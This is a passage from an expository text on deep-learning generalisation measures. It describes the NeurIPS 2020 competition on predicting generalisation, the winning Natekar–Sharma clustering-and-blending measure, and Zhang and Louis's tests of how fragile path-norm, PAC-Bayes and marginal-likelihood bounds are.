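They also explain how a correct bound can depend on a quantity that does not cause good generalisation. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector for which every training example has a margin of at least 1. A valid bound on its test error grows with the length of this vector. But halving the vector after training changes no predictions, so its length cannot determine the test error. The length reflects how easily the data can be separated, and the bound is valid only for the vector that the training rule produces.

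### A competition on hidden networks

Researchers can also tune a measure, even unintentionally, to the networks they test it on. A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference reduced this risk by hiding the networks from participants. Participants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, and the organisers ran this code on their own servers (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers ranked the entries by the same kind of conditional information score as in the 2019 study, which does not depend on whether a measure rises or falls as generalisation improves.

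Participants could download two sets of networks. The organisers used two hidden sets for a provisional ranking and four more to determine the winner. The networks in those four sets classified flowers, pets, clothing and CIFAR-10 images.

The winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), describe their method in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. They multiplied the Davies–Bouldin index of a network's internal activations by the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The index measures how tightly the activations cluster by class. For two classes, it is the sum of their spreads divided by the distance between their centres. If both spreads are 1, the index is 0.5 when the centres are 4 apart and 1 when they are 2 apart. A network that has memorised individual images, or wrong labels, is more likely to misclassify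 a blend.

The table shows scores on the final tasks, multiplied by 100, for the winning measure and for Natekar and Sharma's second-best entry, which uses the average margin on blended images.

| Networks | Clustering × blending error | Margin on blended images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, downloadable | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| House numbers, downloadable | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| Flowers, final | 44.0 | 11.5 |
| Pets, final | 12.6 | 22.0 |
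| Fashion-MNIST, final | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, final | 25.9 | 20.8 |

The winning measure did not work reliably. It scored zero on one set of CIFAR-10 networks and 25.9 on another with a different architecture and data augmentation. On the two downloadable sets, a standard sharpness measure scored 1.8 and 15.9, and the VC dimension scored zero on both.

Natekar and Sharma's measure needs only about 1% of the training examples and no labelled test data, so it could be useful for choosing between networks. But it does not bound any network's error.

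### Small changes to training

The rankings above use only the direction in which a measure changes. Zhang and Louis also looked at the size of the change and the shape of the curve. They argue that a measure that captures why networks generalise should not change much when a small adjustment to training hardly affects the test error. They call measures that fail this test fragile.

One study trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST and computed the path norm divided by the square root of the number of images. Test error was similar for all three training methods in the study's table.

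| Optimiser and learning rate | Typical starting value | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | 0.1 | goes both up and down |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls about 10,000-fold |

Dividing by the square root accounts for only a 22-fold fall, so most of the change in the last row comes from the norm itself. This result is more damaging because the path norm was one of the better measures in both earlier studies.

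A possible cause can be seen in linear regression, where many sets of weights can fit the data and the training method determines which one it finds. The norms of these solutions scale differently with the amount of data. For example, as data are added, the L1.5 norm keeps changing in one direction if training finds the solution with the smallest ordinary (L2) norm, but levels off if training finds the solution with the smallest L1.5 norm. Zhang and Louis suggest that changing the optimiser or learning rate of a deep network may have a similar effect.

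The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training data. With momentum, ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data, and its path norm then slowly fell. With Adam at the same learning rate, it took about 114 passes, and the path norm kept rising afterwards. The rise is probably because larger scores still lower the cross-entropy loss when every label is already right. If so, the path norm partly depends on how long training continues.

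Zhang and Louis also made the task harder by wrongly labelling a growing share of 10,000 training images. With both optimisers, the path norm rose with the share of wrong labels at one learning rate and fell at another.

### A measure that misses the data

A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training method but did not reflect differences in test error between datasets. It is essentially the complexity term of the bound for Gaussian noise around the trained weights, with the prior centred on zero. For a given training set size, the data affect it only through the length of the weight vector and the amount of noise that the weights tolerate. With the same architecture and settings, its values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were almost identical at every training set size, although the test errors were clearly different and fell at different rates as the training sets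 grew.

With wrong labels, the measure rose only from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam and stayed between 12 and 13 under gradient descent with momentum. Changing the optimiser had a much larger effect on it than corrupting the labels. The theorem remains true in every case, because no error rate can exceed 3.6. But if the measure has the same value for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it cannot explain why networks do better on MNIST.

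The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis tracks the difficulty of the data. It ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly and followed the test error as the amount of data and the share of wrong labels changed, as in the original experiments.

Zhang and Louis then shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network is not designed around which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same shuffle to every image should not affect it. A convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels and should do worse. Shuffling each image independently destroys the pattern for both types of network.

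| Shuffle | Fully connected, test error | Fully connected, bound | ResNet-50, test error | ResNet-50, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3% | 14.2% | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| Same for every image | about 3% | 14.2% | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| Independent | 49–50% | 53.2% | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The bound changed when and only when the test error did. With independent shuffles, the path norm of the fully connected network ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimiser and when training stopped. Some of these values were lower than those for unshuffled images.

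### Whether a measure should depend on the optimiser

Sensitivity to the optimiser could be a strength in a measure, because different optimisers find different functions. Zhang and Louis agree, but only where the function changes. The path-norm experiments do not show whether it did, because two networks with the same test error can still make different mistakes.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem. In a network with suitable normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the output. Zhang and Louis prove that raising the learning rate and adjusting the weight decay can make the weights of such a network grow exponentially during training without changing the function at any step. If the weights grow by an extra 0.1% per step, they are about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. In the experiment, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures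 rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed almost flat. A bound based on the larger values would still hold but would be needlessly loose, as with the rescaling of flatness bounds.

Researchers who work on normalised measures might object that only the crude versions are fragile. Zhang and Louis tested several improved versions and still found reversals, but their figures partly support the objection. They compared networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, across two datasets and three architectures, and calculated the typical factor by which each measure differed.

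| Measure | Typical factor between networks with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to the size of each weight | 1.09 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, same noise for every weight | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10^28 |

Scaling the noise to the weights removes most of the variation in the PAC-Bayes measure. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. The number of weights, for example, does not vary at all but predicts generalisation poorly.

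The marginal-likelihood bound is open to a similar criticism. Its infinite-width (Gaussian process) approximation leaves out the optimiser, data augmentation and feature learning (how training changes a network's internal representations). The bound may therefore be stable only because it omits things that matter in practice. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and use the bound as a reference point for testing other measures. They add that Gaussian processes closely match real networks on the datasets they tested. They recommend repeating the tests where this no longer holds, and a measure based on the trained weights might do better there.

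The bound's stability under different optimisers and longer training is weak evidence for it, because the bound does not depend on the trained weights. The tests with wrong labels, different datasets and shuffled pixels are stronger evidence, because the bound could have failed them.
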